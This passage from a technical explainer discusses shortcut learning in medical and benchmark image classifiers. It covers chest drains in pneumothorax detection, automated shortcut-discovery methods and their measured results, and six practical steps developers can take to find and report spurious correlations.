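The chest drains also show how group labels can suggest the wrong cause. Many medical datasets record a patient's sex, so developers can easily define groups by it. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a gap between male and female patients in pneumothorax detection. The gap was significant when drains appeared in their natural proportions ($p < 0.001$), but not when both sexes had the same proportion of drains ($p > 0.1$). The second result does not prove that the gap disappeared, but it suggests that drains caused much of it.

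A developer who selected models by accuracy on the sex with the lower accuracy would have measured the effect of drains only indirectly and imprecisely. A model could be equally accurate for both sexes and still fail on untreated patients of both. This is less encouraging than Sagawa and colleagues' experiment with lipstick as a proxy for gender.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this kind of confusion by sampling the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group. It reports that models that combine images and text can fail on particular diagnoses despite good overall accuracy. This shows that large pretrained models need to be checked by diagnosis too, but the paper does not test how to select among them.

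Labelling one shortcut correctly also does not protect a model against the others. When Alavi edited the training images to remove four of eight artificial shortcuts, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the remaining four did not hold.

### Automatic searches for unknown shortcuts

Newer methods suggest possible shortcuts for a person to check. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) search a trained network for shortcuts using only class labels. They split its internal activations into a small number of concepts, each illustrated by image patches. For every misclassified image, they nudge the activations toward the correct prediction. A concept is a suspected shortcut if the nudge tends to add it to images the network wrongly left out of a class and remove it from images the network wrongly put in that class.

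On Waterbirds, the suspicious concepts had an average correlation of 0.39 with the true background, compared with 0.15 for other concept-attribute pairs. On CelebA, the corresponding figures for gender were 0.16 and 0.12. Suppressing the top-ranked concepts, without retraining, improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. The CelebA concepts may therefore represent a real shortcut that the gender labels describe poorly. However, Vitry and colleagues chose the patch size and number of concepts after checking how well the concepts matched the known Waterbirds backgrounds, so these settings relied on knowing the shortcut.

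Alavi also tests a search in which AI models suggest the shortcuts. A vision-language model describes images that the classifier gets wrong or barely right, and images it confidently gets right. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "the background matters". The system then edits images to test each hypothesis and retrains the classifier on edited images in which the suspected feature has changed.

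| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Search with the benchmark's own editing tools | 93.5% | 94.1% | – |
| Search with AI-generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |
| DFR, with group labels | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |

UrbanCars is a set of car images with two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. The search identified both, as well as the background on Waterbirds and gender on CelebA. But the second row depends on exact tools for changing these features, and those tools exist only because the people who built the benchmarks knew the shortcuts. Generated edits are the fairer test for an unknown shortcut, but they were much less reliable. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background.

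Other automatic searches also have uneven results. In the same comparison, the method from *ShortcutProbe* (2025), which used only class labels for validation, raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 82.4%. It brought no improvement on either version of Spawrious, a dataset in which location is the shortcut.

In two smaller checks, Alavi tested CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, and a language classifier. Removing the background or the watermark affected CLIP in the same direction as the smaller network, so large-scale pretraining had not removed its reliance on them. The language classifier learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and was tested on HANS, a set of examples designed to defeat common shortcuts. Accuracy was 59.0% with ERM, 62.8% when the search chose which kinds of rewritten sentences to train on, and 64.7% with all 12 kinds. The search had found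 only differences in style, so using every kind of rewrite worked at least as well as trying to identify the shortcut.

### What a developer can do

1. **Inspect errors with someone who knows the subject.** A radiologist recognized the chest drains, and a developer without medical training might not have. The reviewer should look at each class separately and compare its errors with examples that the model gets confidently right. If a pattern accounts for 10% of the errors, a random sample of about 90 errors has a 95% chance of containing at least five examples of it. Given the trouble that Delzer and Bender had with SpRAy, images and maps are best reviewed together. For cues that people cannot see, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) offers a statistical test for accepting or rejecting a suspected shortcut.

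2. **Collect data from a new setting.** Class labels are enough for this test, because a drop in accuracy can reveal a shortcut that nobody has named. With 200 examples, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 2.5 points. The new setting has to break the correlation, however. X-rays from a second hospital would not expose the drain problem if that hospital also takes most of its images after treatment, whereas X-rays taken before treatment would. A drop can also mean that the new images are simply harder, so somebody still has to inspect the errors.

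3. **Keep records of where the data came from.** Date, location, device and source cost little to save and are hard to reconstruct later. They let a developer check whether a feature's relation to the label changes between settings, and they make it easier to hold out a whole source for testing.

4. **Test each suspicion against a placebo.** If replacing a land background with a water background changes the predictions, the developer should compare the effect with that of swapping one land background for another. When Alavi used minor pixel changes as the control instead, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits. With placebos of the same kind as the real edit, it confirmed none.

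5. **Label what turns up, starting with the held-out data.** The new attribute should be crossed with the existing groups, because the worst accuracy may occur where two shortcuts fail together. If a combination is missing or very rare, the developer needs to collect examples of it, since relabelling the same data cannot supply them.

6. **State which shortcuts were tested.** "Robust to spurious correlations" is too broad a claim for any of these methods. For the watermark example, an adequate statement would give the selection rule, the worst-group accuracy for every combination of background and watermark, and the number of images in the smallest group. It would also mention that the watermark was found only after training, and list attributes that nobody checked, such as the season or the type of camera.
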